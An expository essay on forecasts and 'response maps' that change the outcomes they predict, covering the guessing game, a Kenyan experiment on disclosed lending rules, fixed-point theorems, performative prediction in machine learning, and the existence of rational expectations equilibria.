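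Morone and colleagues tested absorption with the *guessing game*. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, often two-thirds, wins. With two-thirds, it makes no sense to choose a number above 67, because the average cannot exceed 100. If nobody does, it makes no sense to choose one above 44 either, and repeating the argument leaves only zero, the equilibrium. The experimenters told none, some or all of the players how to derive it.

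If only some players have been told the theory, a player who follows it will probably lose, because zero is the best choice only when everyone has accepted the theory. Suppose that uninformed players choose 30, and that informed players know this and know how many of each there are. In a large group, the informed players' best choice is 15 if half the players are informed, and 5 if 90% are.

The guessing game shows why a response map is harder to absorb than an equilibrium. Players who expect an average of a should choose two-thirds of a, so the game's response map is M(a) = 2a/3. Suppose the organiser publishes this map and announces an average of 30. The map then predicts an average of 20, but players who believe that prediction will choose two-thirds of 20, or about 13. Every entry fails in this way except the one for zero, which is the equilibrium. People could therefore fully absorb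 the equilibrium and still make almost the whole map false.

The laboratory evidence on absorption is also weak. *On the Absorbability of Economic Theories* (2009) describes pilot and classroom experiments but urges extreme caution in interpreting them, because they had little statistical validity and questionable methods. It argues that researchers must test absorption separately for each theory, because absorption depends on whether people understand the theory, accept it, and can fit it into how they already think. *On The Absorbability Of Herd Behaviour And Informational Cascades* (Morone, Fiore and Sandri, 2007) applies the question to situations in which people copy those who chose before them.

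### A disclosed rule in Kenya

A much larger experiment tested whether people react when an institution reveals how it will judge them. Björkegren and colleagues worked with the Busara Center in Nairobi and gave 1,557 smartphone owners an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated digital lenders, which use such data to decide whom to lend to. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid participants according to how the app classified them. One weekly message offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) if the app classified them as high earners.

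The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a standard rule or a *strategy-robust* rule. They fitted the standard rule to phone use in weeks when nobody had a reason to change their habits, while the strategy-robust rule allowed for the ways people would change their habits to earn more. Within each group, all participants learned what the app was designed to predict, and a random subset also saw the rule.

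The researchers tried to make the rule easy to use. Focus groups had trouble with decimals and complicated arithmetic (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix), so the app gave the formula in words and whole numbers. One participant might read that the week's payment was 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Sliders let participants see how much they would earn if they called or texted more or less. The rules used at most three kinds of behaviour, although the app recorded more than a thousand.

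Disclosure changed what people did. When participants knew the rule, 75.4% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 38.5% when they did not. Most of the individual estimates were imprecise, and only 16.7% were both in the rewarded direction and statistically significant when participants knew the rule, compared with 14.0% when they did not. Disclosure had a clearer effect on the rule's accuracy, which the researchers measured by how far payments typically differed from what they would have been if based on each person's actual characteristics.

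| Rule | Typical error if secret | Typical error if disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. The disclosed strategy-robust rule did 9.3% worse than the secret standard rule. Designing a predictor to account for readers' reactions can thus make the loss of accuracy from disclosure much smaller, though some loss remains.

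The experiment weakens the argument that ordinary people will not respond to the details of a model. The participants were not data scientists, but they responded to a formula once they had it in plain words, with a calculator and a payment attached. However, the formula was a decision rule, which describes what the institution will do if a person behaves in a certain way, whereas a response map describes how people will behave if the institution makes a certain announcement.

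Björkegren and colleagues estimated something like a response map but kept it private. In earlier weeks they had paid participants for single activities, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, and measured how much their behaviour changed. The number of texts people sent was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. The researchers used these results to build a model in which each person's behaviour is their usual behaviour plus a shift, which is larger for bigger rewards and smaller for behaviours that are harder to change. The model predicted behaviour under every linear rule they might announce, including rules they never tried. They used these predictions to choose the strategy-robust rule, much as the bridge service's staff could consult a private map before deciding what to announce.

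For the disclosed standard rule, the model predicted a typical error of $7.78, far above the actual $4.64. For the disclosed strategy-robust rule, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. One plausible explanation is that the standard rule relied more on habits that are easy to change, so its predicted error depended heavily on how much people would change them. A published map would have contained both predictions, and readers could not have told which was accurate.

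Asking people how they would react is not an easy substitute for such experiments. The researchers estimated the costs of changing seven kinds of phone use, first from people's behaviour and then from their answers to hypothetical questions. The highest cost was about a hundred times the lowest when estimated from behaviour, but less than twice the lowest when estimated from the answers.

Participants in Kenya also lacked some of the reasons drivers have for reacting to a map. Each participant's payment depended only on their own phone use. If the researchers had published how other people responded to each rule, participants would have learned little that could raise their earnings, and might well have ignored it. A commuter's travel time, by contrast, depends directly on what other commuters do. A lender with a fixed budget would create a similar dependence, because applicants would compete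 with everyone else who had adjusted their behaviour.

No experiment appears to have published a full response map to the people it describes. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no one who has even collected a distribution map by deploying one model after another in the real world. Such a map would cover only the models that the institution had tried, and collecting it could be very expensive or unethical. Instead, researchers usually assume a mathematical form for people's reactions or apply an assumed reaction to real data. Their simulated readers can react to a map only in ways that the researchers wrote into the simulation.

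### How many steps ahead people think

How far readers carry their reasoning determines whether the original map or some other table best describes what happens after publication. After an announcement of 0.2 on the smooth bridge, the risk is 0.74 if all drivers take the figure at face value and 0.31 if they all look up the entry. If they all assume that everyone else has looked it up, they expect a risk of 0.31, and their response makes it 0.65. Each further step of reasoning changes the outcome, which matches the map only when drivers take the announcement at face value.

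The guessing game roughly measures how many steps of reasoning people take. A player who thinks the others choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason that way picks 22, and one more step leads to 15. In a Danish internet version with a prize of 5,000 kroner, only about 2% of players chose zero, and most chose numbers around 30, which is close to a single step.

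These figures probably understate what people are capable of. Someone who can follow the argument to zero, but expects the others to choose 30, should choose about 20. A low number of steps can therefore reflect limited reasoning or a realistic view of the other players. But players in the guessing game have nothing to do except think about the game, and they know that a prize depends on it. Many commuters with a map would take no steps at all. A reasonable first guess is that those who did use it would look up the entry and go no further.

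Whether readers reach the equilibrium also depends on the direction of their response. In the usual guessing game, a higher expected average leads to higher choices, so players who stop reasoning early all choose numbers above the equilibrium of zero. Experimenters have also run versions with negative feedback, in which a higher expected average leads to lower choices, and players are more likely to reach the equilibrium in these. The smooth bridge, which also has negative feedback, suggests one reason. If half the drivers expect 0.74 and half expect 0.31, the first half are too cautious and the second half too bold. Their errors largely cancel, and the bridge jams with probability 0.48, close to the self-consistent value of 0.5. A crowd can therefore come near the fixed point even though hardly anyone in it has found it. The map's entry for 0.2 is still wrong, because it gives 0.74 instead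 of 0.48.

AI systems could also read maps. Harel defines a reaction to cover any agent that acts on its beliefs, and allows that advanced AI systems might in principle be such agents. The navigation app on the step-shaped bridge is a simpler case, since it can apply its threshold to an entry without believing anything. Software like this removes the main obstacle that Kehrenberg and colleagues describe. Few commuters will study a table before driving home, but an assistant could check it every evening for all its users, so the table's size would matter much less. The share of drivers who in effect use the map, λ, could then rise from a few per cent to nearly 100 per cent, even if no commuter had read it.

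An assistant could also solve M(p) = p immediately, but to decide what to advise, it would still need to know how the other drivers and their assistants are reasoning. If other drivers believe the announced risk of 0.2, the bridge will probably jam, and an assistant that assumes a risk of 0.5 makes the same mistake as a player who chooses zero when the others choose 30.

If many readers use the same assistant, this could also stop errors from cancelling out. On the step-shaped bridge, after an announcement of 0.3, if half the drivers' apps use the announcement and half use the map's entry, and their effects add in proportion, the risk is 0.5. If all the drivers run the same software and it uses the map's entry, they all divert at once and the risk falls to 0.2.

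## Maps that stay correct after publication

The map of R lists a jam probability of 0.74 for a forecast of 0.2 on the smooth bridge, but when 30% of drivers look up that entry, the probability is 0.610. Changing the entry to 0.610 wouldn't correct it, because the drivers who look it up would worry less, more of them would come, and the probability would rise to 0.642. An entry of about 0.635 would be correct, because the resulting probability would match it.

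The service needs an entry like this for every forecast at once. Let T(M) be the map that lists what actually happens once the service has published M:

T(M)(p) = S(M, p) for every p.

T is an *operator*, a function that turns one whole map into another. If all drivers look up the entry, for example, T turns the map 0.9 − 0.8p into 0.18 + 0.64p. A map M is self-consistent if T(M) = M, so the service is again looking for a fixed point, but this one is a function instead of a number.

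Economists have worked with operators of this kind since the early 1970s. QuantEcon's online lecture *Rational Expectations Equilibrium* sets out a model, based on work by Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott, in which firms can change their output only gradually, so they need to predict the whole industry's output. The firms share a belief about the rule that links next period's output to today's, and acting on that belief brings about an actual rule that may differ from it. With the lecture's figures, firms that expect next period's output to be 95.5 plus 0.95 times today's produce about 96.95 plus 0.9537 times today's. Output would settle at 1,910 under the rule they believe, but it settles near 2,095 under the rule they bring about. The belief that matches the rule it brings about is roughly 95.08 plus 0.9525 times today's output, under which output settles near 2,000.

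QuantEcon's *Expectations and Behavior* notes that the equilibrium here is a function, H, whereas in a market where firms choose only once it is a number. Nobody publishes H, but the equation H = T(H) has the same form as the condition for a self-consistent map.

If readers ignore the map, the equation is trivial, because T(M) is R whatever the service publishes, so R is the only correct map. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* describes a similar case. Policy makers order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 infections exceeds one half. Infections stay low with distancing and are high without it, so no single forecast is correct. But a two-line table that forecasts infections with and without distancing stays correct whatever the forecaster announces, because the forecast affects infections only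 through the policy. Cases in which readers react to the table itself are harder.

### One equation for each entry

Suppose the map affects the risk after a forecast p only through M(p), the entry that drivers look up that evening. Then the equation for a forecast of 0.2 involves only M(0.2), so the service can solve for that entry independently of the rest of the map.

Let s(m) be the risk when the service announces 0.2 and the map's entry for 0.2 is m. The entry is correct if s(m) = m. This is the Grunberg–Modigliani–Simon problem with the entry in place of the forecast. If s is continuous, the same proof by the intermediate value theorem shows that at least one correct entry exists. The service can repeat this for every other forecast to build a map. If a forecast has several correct entries, the service can use the smallest.

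With 30% of drivers looking up the entry, the equation on the smooth bridge is

M(p) = 0.7(0.9 − 0.8p) + 0.3(0.9 − 0.8M(p)),

and its solution is M(p) = (0.9 − 0.56p)/1.24.

| Forecast announced | Entry in the map of R | Risk if the service publishes the map of R | Entry in the correct map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.684 | 0.726 |
| 0.2 | 0.740 | 0.610 | 0.635 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
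| 0.8 | 0.260 | 0.390 | 0.365 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.316 | 0.274 |

The correct map is flatter than R because drivers who look up a high entry stay away, and drivers who look up a low entry come. If all drivers look up the entry, the correct map lists 0.5 for every forecast, since the announcement itself then affects nobody.

This argument requires the risk to vary continuously with the entry, but the risk need not vary continuously with the forecast. R can jump at a forecast of 0.5, or at a hundred different forecasts, and each equation still has a solution. If the risk jumps as the entry changes, an equation may have no solution.

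### Entries that affect one another

Readers may also react to parts of the map that have nothing to do with tonight's forecast. Suppose the service uses only eleven forecasts, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and a newspaper prints the average of the eleven entries. If 30% of drivers react to this average as they would to a forecast, and the rest react to the announcement, then

S(M, p) = 0.7R(p) + 0.3R(a),

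where a is the average entry. Changing the entry for 0.2 now changes the average, and with it the risk after every other forecast, so the service must solve all eleven equations together. On the smooth bridge this is easy. The average works out at 0.5, and the correct map is M(p) = 0.7R(p) + 0.15, with an entry of 0.668 for a forecast of 0.2.

If readers react in more complicated ways, there may be no formula for the solution, but Brouwer's theorem still guarantees that one exists if T is continuous, meaning that small enough changes to the entries cause only small changes in the outcomes. A map with eleven entries is a point in an eleven-dimensional cube, and T takes each point of the cube to a point in the same cube. Brouwer proved that any continuous function from a compact, convex set in a space like this to itself has a fixed point. The cube is compact because it is bounded and includes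 its edges, and convex because it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

The pencil drawing that proves the theorem for one forecast does not work for two or more, as Nachbar (2022) explains in *Fixed Point Theorems*. With two forecasts, a map is a point in a square, and the graph of T is a two-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional cube. The points where T(M) = M lie on another two-dimensional surface, which corresponds to the diagonal in the drawing. A continuous graph has to cross the diagonal because the diagonal cuts the square in two. The surface that replaces it doesn't divide the four-dimensional cube this way, so the graph might conceivably wind around it.

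Nachbar's proof starts with points whose coordinates are non-negative and add up to 1. With three coordinates, these points form a triangle. The proof divides this triangle into many small ones and labels each corner with a coordinate that the function reduces there. By Sperner's lemma, at least one small triangle has all three labels. As the triangles shrink, corners with all three labels approach a single point, where the function cannot increase any coordinate. Since the coordinates must still add up to 1, the function cannot reduce any of them either, so the point is fixed. The result also holds for the cube because one can continuously deform any compact, convex set into a triangle or its counterpart in the right number of dimensions.

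The theorem can fail on a set with a hole, and convexity rules out holes. Nachbar's example is a disc with its centre cut out. Rotating this ring by half a turn is continuous but moves every point. The set of all possible maps has no such hole.

### Infinitely many forecasts

If the service may announce any number from 0 to 1, a map has infinitely many entries, and Brouwer's theorem no longer covers it. *Fixated by Fixed Points* (Shapiro, 2013) gives an example from the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani of a continuous operation with no fixed point. It acts on infinite lists of numbers whose squares add up to no more than 1. The operation moves every number one place to the right and puts in first place 1 minus the length of the list, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squares. The result is always another list of the same kind. If the operation left some list unchanged, all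 the numbers in that list would be equal, and their squares could have a finite sum only if every number were zero. But the operation turns a list of zeros into one that starts with 1.

These lists fill a closed, bounded and convex set, but the set is not compact. In general, a set is compact if every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that closes in on some member of the set. Bounded lists of eleven numbers always have such subsequences, but continuous maps need not. Suppose that a bank's depositors exaggerate whatever the map shows, so that

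T(M)(p) = 3M(p)² − 2M(p)³.

An entry of 0.4 leads to a failure risk of 0.352, and an entry of 0.6 leads to 0.648. If the bank's regulator publishes M(p) = p and then repeatedly replaces each entry with the failure risk it led to, an entry of 0.4 becomes 0.352, then 0.284, and continues towards zero, while entries above 0.5 rise towards 1. The map's slope at 0.5 grows by half each round and exceeds 50 after ten rounds. Every map in the sequence is continuous, but the sequence has no continuous limit because the maps approach one that jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.5. *The topology of C(K)* uses a similar sequence to show how compactness fails.

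Juliusz Schauder proved in 1930 that Brouwer's theorem also holds in infinitely many dimensions as long as the set is compact and convex. To use this result, the service needs such a set of maps, and T must send every map in the set to a map in the set. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, a set of continuous functions is compact if and only if it is closed, bounded and *equicontinuous* (Michigan State University, *The Arzela-Ascoli Theorem*, 1999). Equicontinuity means that for any tolerance, say 0.01, there is one distance such that, in every map in the set, forecasts closer together than that distance have entries within 0.01 of each other. The depositors' maps are not equicontinuous because they become steeper without limit.

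The simplest way to pass the test is to put a common limit L on how steep the maps can be. Every map in the set must then satisfy

|M(p) − M(q)| ≤ L|p − q| for all forecasts p and q.

Brown University's *The Arzelà-Ascoli Theorem* (2023) proves that a shared limit of this kind, called a Lipschitz constant, makes the functions equicontinuous. Maps with finitely many entries don't need this limit, because any bounded set of them is equicontinuous.

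Suppose that whenever a map is no steeper than L, the outcomes it leads to are no steeper than L either. Then T sends the set of these maps into itself. The set is also convex, since a blend of two maps is never steeper than the steeper of the two. If T is continuous, Schauder's theorem gives a self-consistent map no steeper than L. On the smooth bridge, with 30% of drivers looking up the entry, L = 0.8 works, because the outcomes can be no steeper than 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.752. The same L works if some of these drivers follow the newspaper's average instead, because the average is the same for every forecast and adds nothing to the slope.

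The requirement is sufficient but not necessary. No limit L above zero works for the depositors, because a map that passes through 0.5 at the steepest permitted slope leads to outcomes 1.5 times as steep there. But a map that lists 0.5 for every forecast is correct for them. A threshold in the response to announcements doesn't necessarily rule out a correct map either. If the outcomes jump only at 0.5, the service can treat the forecasts below 0.5 and those at or above 0.5 as two separate intervals and limit the slope within each, since the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem doesn't require the forecasts to form a single interval.

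### Republishing until the map is correct

Brouwer's and Schauder's theorems establish that a correct map exists, but on their own they don't give the service a way to find it. Stefan Banach's contraction theorem does, under a stronger condition. The distance between two maps is the largest gap between their entries for the same forecast. The condition is that, for some constant c below 1, the distance between T(M) and T(N) is never more than c times the distance between M and N. This means that if two maps differ, the outcomes they lead to differ by less.

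There is then exactly one self-consistent map. There can't be two, because T would leave both unchanged, but it shrinks the distance between any two different maps. The service can reach the self-consistent map from any starting map by repeatedly publishing a map, observing the outcomes, and publishing those as the next map. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most c. By a bound in Shapiro's proof, the error after n rounds is at most cⁿ/(1 − c) times the size of the first correction, so the service can judge early how many rounds it will need.

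The condition concerns only how strongly readers respond to the map. It doesn't require continuity in p, a finite list of forecasts or a limit on steepness. On the smooth bridge, c is 0.8 times the share of drivers who look up the entry, so it is 0.24 if the share is 30%.

If c equals 1, republishing can fail even though a correct map exists. If readers do the opposite of what they read, so that T(M) = 1 − M, the maps alternate forever, as the single forecasts did when R(p) was 1 − p. The correct map is 0.5 everywhere, halfway between them. The operator in the Lucas–Prescott model is also not a contraction, and according to QuantEcon, applying it repeatedly may not lead to the equilibrium. A common remedy is to move only part of the way from the current map towards the observed outcomes. In the 1 − M example, moving halfway reaches the correct map in one step. Partial moves don't change the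 fixed points, because the map still stops changing only when it matches the observed outcomes.

Carrying out these rounds in public would be slow, and every map before the last would be wrong. In the earlier example, measuring even eleven entries took about three years. The theorem also assumes that drivers react to the fifth map exactly as they would have if it had been the first. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the basic theory of performative prediction makes the same assumption about deployed models. Drivers who have seen four maps retracted might stop reading them. A service that knows S can avoid these problems by calculating the rounds privately and publishing only the final map.

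### A correct map with no correct forecast

The step-shaped bridge, where no single forecast is self-consistent, can still have a correct map. Suppose the navigation app applies its threshold to the announced forecast and accounts for 60% of the effect on traffic. The other 40% comes from contrarian drivers who look up the entry, and whose behaviour on its own would lead to a jam with probability 1 − M(p). Then

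S(M, p) = 0.6R(p) + 0.4(1 − M(p)),

where R(p) is 0.8 for forecasts below 0.5 and 0.2 for all others. If the service starts by publishing R and replaces each map with the outcomes it leads to, the two lines change as follows.

| Map | Entry for forecasts below 0.5 | Entry for forecasts of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| the map of R | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| first revision | 0.560 | 0.440 |
| second revision | 0.656 | 0.344 |
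| third revision | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| fourth revision | 0.633 | 0.367 |
| limit | 0.629 | 0.371 |

Each revision overshoots, but the error shrinks to 40% of its previous size, so Banach's theorem applies with c = 0.4. The limits also follow directly from the equations. For forecasts below 0.5, the entry m satisfies m = 0.88 − 0.4m, so m = 0.88/1.4, or about 0.629. For forecasts of 0.5 or more, m = 0.52 − 0.4m, so m = 0.52/1.4, or about 0.371.

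This map gives the correct risk for every forecast the service could announce, but no forecast p equals the resulting risk M(p). A forecast below 0.5 leads to a risk of 0.629, and a forecast of 0.5 or more leads to 0.371. A different mix of drivers wouldn't change this, because the upper line stays above 0.5 and the lower line below it as long as the app has any influence.

The service can still tell drivers the true risk. If it announces 0.4, drivers can look up 0.4 in the map and find 0.629, which remains the probability of a jam after they have all read it. The announced figure is now a label for a line of the table, and the entry on that line is the forecast. This works only because the app responds to the label while the drivers respond to the entry. The app's response jumps at a threshold, but the label stays fixed while the service adjusts the entry, and the drivers respond smoothly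 to that adjustment. If the app also applied its threshold to the entry, the original difficulty could return.

Even on the smooth bridge, where a forecast of 0.5 is self-consistent as long as nobody has a map, no map would be correct if publishing one prompted readers to jump over whatever entry they found. So a correct map and a correct forecast can each exist without the other. Whether a forecast can be correct depends on R, whether a map can be correct depends on S, and R and S need not behave alike.

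### Deployed models are functions too

Machine learning researchers study published functions that change the world they describe. For example, a bank's credit model takes facts about an applicant, called *features*, and returns a predicted risk of default. When the bank starts using the model, applicants respond and the data change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. The bank then has no reason to retrain it, because the new data would lead to the same model. Retraining the model corresponds to republishing the map, and a stable model is a fixed point of retraining.

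The existence proofs use the same family of theorems. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use Banach's theorem to prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, compared with how sharply the training objective penalises departures from the best model. In earlier work with colleagues, they used Kakutani's theorem to prove that stable models exist under weaker conditions. Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to cases where one step can have several answers, as when several models fit the data equally well. Both proofs need the data to respond without jumps, but *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) finds stable random mixtures of models without that assumption.

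These results treat a model as a list of parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) instead look for a fixed point among prediction functions. They assume that the data depend on the model only through its predictions. Working with functions suits neural networks because common training objectives are convex (bowl-shaped) in the predictions but not in the parameters. Under their conditions, retraining is a contraction on the space of prediction functions, so by Banach's theorem there is exactly one stable function.

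Mofakhami and colleagues tested their theory on a public credit-scoring dataset with simulated applicants. The simulation rejects applicants more often when the network predicts a higher risk of default. Rejected applicants then replace features that are easy to change, such as the number of open credit lines, with the values of another person chosen at random. Increasing a setting called δ raises every applicant's chance of rejection and limits how much the prediction can affect it. According to the theory, a neural network will come close to a stable function through retraining if δ is above about 0.67, and the network settled as expected at 0.7 and 0.9. The researchers interpret the stable model as one that relies less on the features applicants can manipulate.

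As with maps, a stable model can exist even if retraining never finds it. Mofakhami and colleagues construct a case in which retraining alternates forever between two models, no matter how little the data points move when the model changes. Working through their equations shows that a stable model lies between the two. Their theorem avoids such cases by using a stricter measure of the data's response, which compares the probability of each possible data point before and after the change.

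In the same setting, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) show in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that a stable function exists if the set of available functions is convex and compact. This follows from Schauder's theorem and holds even when retraining is not a contraction, and so may not converge. They also found that training on the average of the last two rounds of data, a counterpart to partial correction, has the same stable models as ordinary retraining but is guaranteed to converge for responses up to about 15% stronger.

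### Features and forecasts

*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) writes the probability of an outcome as p*(x, ŷ), where x is a person's features and ŷ is the prediction they receive. A credit model is a function of x that gives one prediction ŷ for each x, whereas a response map is a function of ŷ that holds the circumstances x fixed and lists what would follow from every prediction.

A bank therefore tests its whole model at once. Thousands of applicants with different features each receive a prediction, and the bank later learns which borrowers defaulted. The bridge service can test only one line of its map each evening. A stable model also doesn't predict what would happen if the bank used another model. The distribution map covers other models, but the theorems about stable models don't assume that anyone publishes it.

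Stability is also a weaker property than self-consistency. A stable model only has to be the best of those available, and if the bank considers only simple formulas, the best of them may still be wrong about many applicants. The theorem of Mofakhami and colleagues also uses a population average to measure the distance between two models. A model can be close to stable by this measure and still be badly wrong about a rare type of applicant, whereas every forecast in a self-consistent map has to be right.

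A response map becomes a model if we treat the announced forecast as a feature. Suppose the service publishes M, picks each evening's forecast at random, and later retrains M to predict jams from the forecast alone, minimising squared error. The best prediction for evenings with a forecast of 0.2 is the share of those evenings on which the bridge jammed, which approaches S(M, 0.2) as the evenings accumulate. M is then stable if M(p) = S(M, p) for every forecast the service uses. But if the service never announces 0.9, retraining doesn't constrain the entry for 0.9, so that entry can still be false even when the map is stable.

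## Response patterns for which no published map is correct

The theorems that guarantee a self-consistent map require outcomes to change continuously as the map changes. If readers switch abruptly from one behaviour to another, there may be no correct map, just as there was no correct forecast for the step-shaped bridge.

Suppose the bridge service can announce only "jam" or "clear", and the bridge then either jams or stays clear. A map's entry for each announcement is one of these two outcomes, so there are four possible maps. All the drivers use the same navigation assistant, which looks up the announcement in the map and uses the entry, not the announcement, as its forecast. If the entry is "jam", the assistant sends everyone by another road and the bridge stays clear. If the entry is "clear", it sends everyone over the bridge, which jams.

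| Map | Entry for "jam" | Entry for "clear" | What follows "jam" | What follows "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | jam | jam | clear | clear |
| B | jam | clear | clear | jam |
| C | clear | jam | jam | clear |
| D | clear | clear | jam | jam |

Every entry is wrong in all four maps. Publishing map A produces the outcomes listed in map D, and publishing D produces those listed in A, so a service that kept correcting its map would alternate between the two forever. The same happens with maps B and C.

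Map C is the map of R if drivers without a map avoid the bridge when they hear "jam" and cross it when they hear "clear". But map C is false once the assistant uses it.

The assistant diverts drivers to save them time, not to discredit the service, which makes this a weak reaction in Harel's sense. It needs to reverse only one entry. If the outcome after "clear" always matched the map and only the outcome after "jam" went against it, each of the four maps would still contain one false entry. With ten possible announcements, all 1,024 maps would still fail, because the argument applies to each entry separately.

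### Probabilities do not close the gap

Perhaps the trouble is that a two-valued entry leaves no room between "jam" and "clear". So let the service announce any p from 0 to 1 and list a probability for each. The assistant now sends everyone over the bridge if the entry is below 0.5 and diverts everyone otherwise:

S(M, p) = 1 if M(p) is below 0.5, and S(M, p) = 0 otherwise.

If the map's entry for a forecast is below 0.5, the bridge is certain to jam, so the entry should have been 1. If the entry is 0.5 or more, the bridge stays clear, so the entry should have been 0. Every entry is therefore wrong by at least 0.5, whatever the forecast.

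This failure comes from the jump in the drivers' response, not from drivers doing the opposite of what they read. Drivers also did the opposite when the outcome was 1 − M(p), but that response had no jump, and a map that listed 0.5 everywhere was correct. The failure also doesn't depend on the exact figures. If the two outcomes were 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0, every entry would still be off by at least 0.4.

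In practice, drivers may use several assistants with different thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51, and the probability of a jam falls in proportion to the share of drivers diverted. The probability then drops steeply but continuously from 1 to 0 over that range, and an entry of 0.5 is correct. The service would need to know the thresholds very precisely to find the correct entry. If they ran from 0.50 to 0.52 instead, an entry of 0.5 would make a jam certain, and the correct entry would be about 0.51.

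### Readers who judge the map as a whole

There can also be no correct map when nobody reverses an entry. Suppose drivers on the step-shaped bridge first check whether the map contains a self-consistent forecast. If it does, they trust the service and respond to its announcements as they did before, so the probability of a jam is R(p), either 0.8 or 0.2. If it doesn't, they decide that the service cannot predict the bridge and ignore its announcements. They then drive out of habit, and the bridge jams with probability 0.6:

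S(M, p) = R(p) if M contains a self-consistent forecast, and S(M, p) = 0.6 if it does not.

Suppose some map M were correct. If M contains a self-consistent forecast, the outcomes are those of R, so M must equal R. But R has no self-consistent forecast. If M contains no self-consistent forecast, the outcome is 0.6 after every announcement, so M must list 0.6 everywhere. But then M's entry for 0.6 is 0.6, which is a self-consistent forecast. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no map is correct.

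The conflict arises only because drivers' response to a forecast depends on all the map's entries together. After an announcement of 0.3, the risk is either 0.8 or 0.6, and listing either figure does not by itself change how drivers respond to 0.3.

The operator T is discontinuous at the map that lists 0.6 everywhere. Changing that map's entry for 0.6 to 0.601 leaves it with no self-consistent forecast, so drivers stop trusting the service. The risk after an announcement of 0.3 then falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the risk after 0.7 rises from 0.2 to 0.6. A change of a millionth would have the same effect. The altered map is almost correct, with one entry wrong by 0.001, whereas with the threshold assistant every entry of every map is wrong by at least 0.5.

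The service can't avoid the problem by publishing only continuous maps. Every continuous map contains a self-consistent forecast, by the Grunberg–Modigliani–Simon theorem, so drivers would always respond according to R. But R jumps at 0.5, so no continuous map can match it.

### Traders who know how prices depend on information

Economists found a similar problem in markets where some traders know more than others. If informed traders have good news about a share, they buy the share and its price rises. Other traders can infer the news from the price, but only if they know which prices go with which news. Dutta and Morris's *The Revelation of Information and Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* describes the standard assumption that traders in a *rational expectations equilibrium* know the map from states of the world to prices. Their trades help set those prices, so the map has to stay correct while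 they use it.

In *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium* (1998), Allen and Jordan trace the existence problem to Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 work on public predictions. John Muth introduced the term "rational expectations" in a 1961 article. The traders' map lists a price for each state of the world instead of an outcome for each forecast. Nobody has to publish it, but it is also a fixed point.

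David Kreps showed in 1977 that there may be no such map. *A new approach to the rational expectations equilibrium* (De Castro, Pesce and Yannelis, 2019) works through the example. An insider and an owner trade a risky share. Its average payoff is 4 in a weak state and 5 in a strong one, with a variance of 1 in both. The insider knows the state but has no shares. The owner has 2 shares in the weak state and 4 in the strong one, but doesn't know the state or the size of this holding when they trade. Both traders dislike risk, and given their preferences, a trader who knows the average payoff m wants to end up with m − p shares at a price of p.

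If the owner can tell which state it is, the two traders together want 2(m − p) shares. This must equal the number of shares that exist, k, so

p = m − k/2.

The price is 4 − 1 = 3 in the weak state and 5 − 2 = 3 in the strong one. The higher payoff in the strong state increases demand, but the larger holding increases supply, and the two effects cancel.

If the owner can't tell the states apart, the effects don't cancel. The insider wants one more share in the strong state than in the weak state at any given price, while the owner makes the same offer in both. The price must therefore be higher in the strong state. If the states are equally likely, it is about 3.5 in the strong state and 3.0 in the weak one. (The owner would be much poorer in the weak state, and so trades almost as if it were certain.)

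| State | Average payoff | Owner's shares | Price if the owner can tell the state | Price if the owner cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak | 4 | 2 | 3 | about 3.0 |
| strong | 5 | 4 | 3 | about 3.5 |

Suppose an exchange publishes a table with a price for each of two states, and each morning announces the price listed for that day's state. If the two listed prices differ, the owner can work out the state from the announcement, and the actual price is 3 in both states. If the listed prices are the same, the owner learns nothing from the announcement, and the actual prices differ, so no table is correct. As with the drivers who searched the map for a self-consistent forecast, the outcome depends on the whole table, in this case on whether its two prices differ.

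De Castro and colleagues also cite a 1977 paper by Jerry Green on the same problem. Their own solution changes how the owner makes decisions. Suppose the owner judges each trade only by its worst case and will sign a contract that leaves the quantity open until later. The owner may sell one share in the weak state and two in the strong one, at a price of 3 in both, without knowing the state. A table that lists a price of 3 for both states is then correct.

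### How exceptional the market example is

Kreps's example depends on an exact coincidence. Suppose the owner has 3.9 shares in the strong state instead of 4. If the owner knows the state, the price in the strong state is 5 − 1.95 = 3.05. A table that lists 3 and 3.05 is now correct, because the owner can tell the states apart by their prices, and the market then produces those prices.

In *Rational Expectations Equilibrium: Generic Existence and the Information Revealed by Prices*, Radner (1979) showed that this holds generally in asset markets where traders receive private signals and only finitely many combinations of signals are possible. He first worked out the price each combination would produce if every trader knew all the signals. If these prices all differ, traders can infer the signals from them, so the prices are correct. Two of the prices are equal only if the traders' beliefs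 satisfy an exact equation, so nearly all markets of this kind have an equilibrium, a result economists call *generic existence*.

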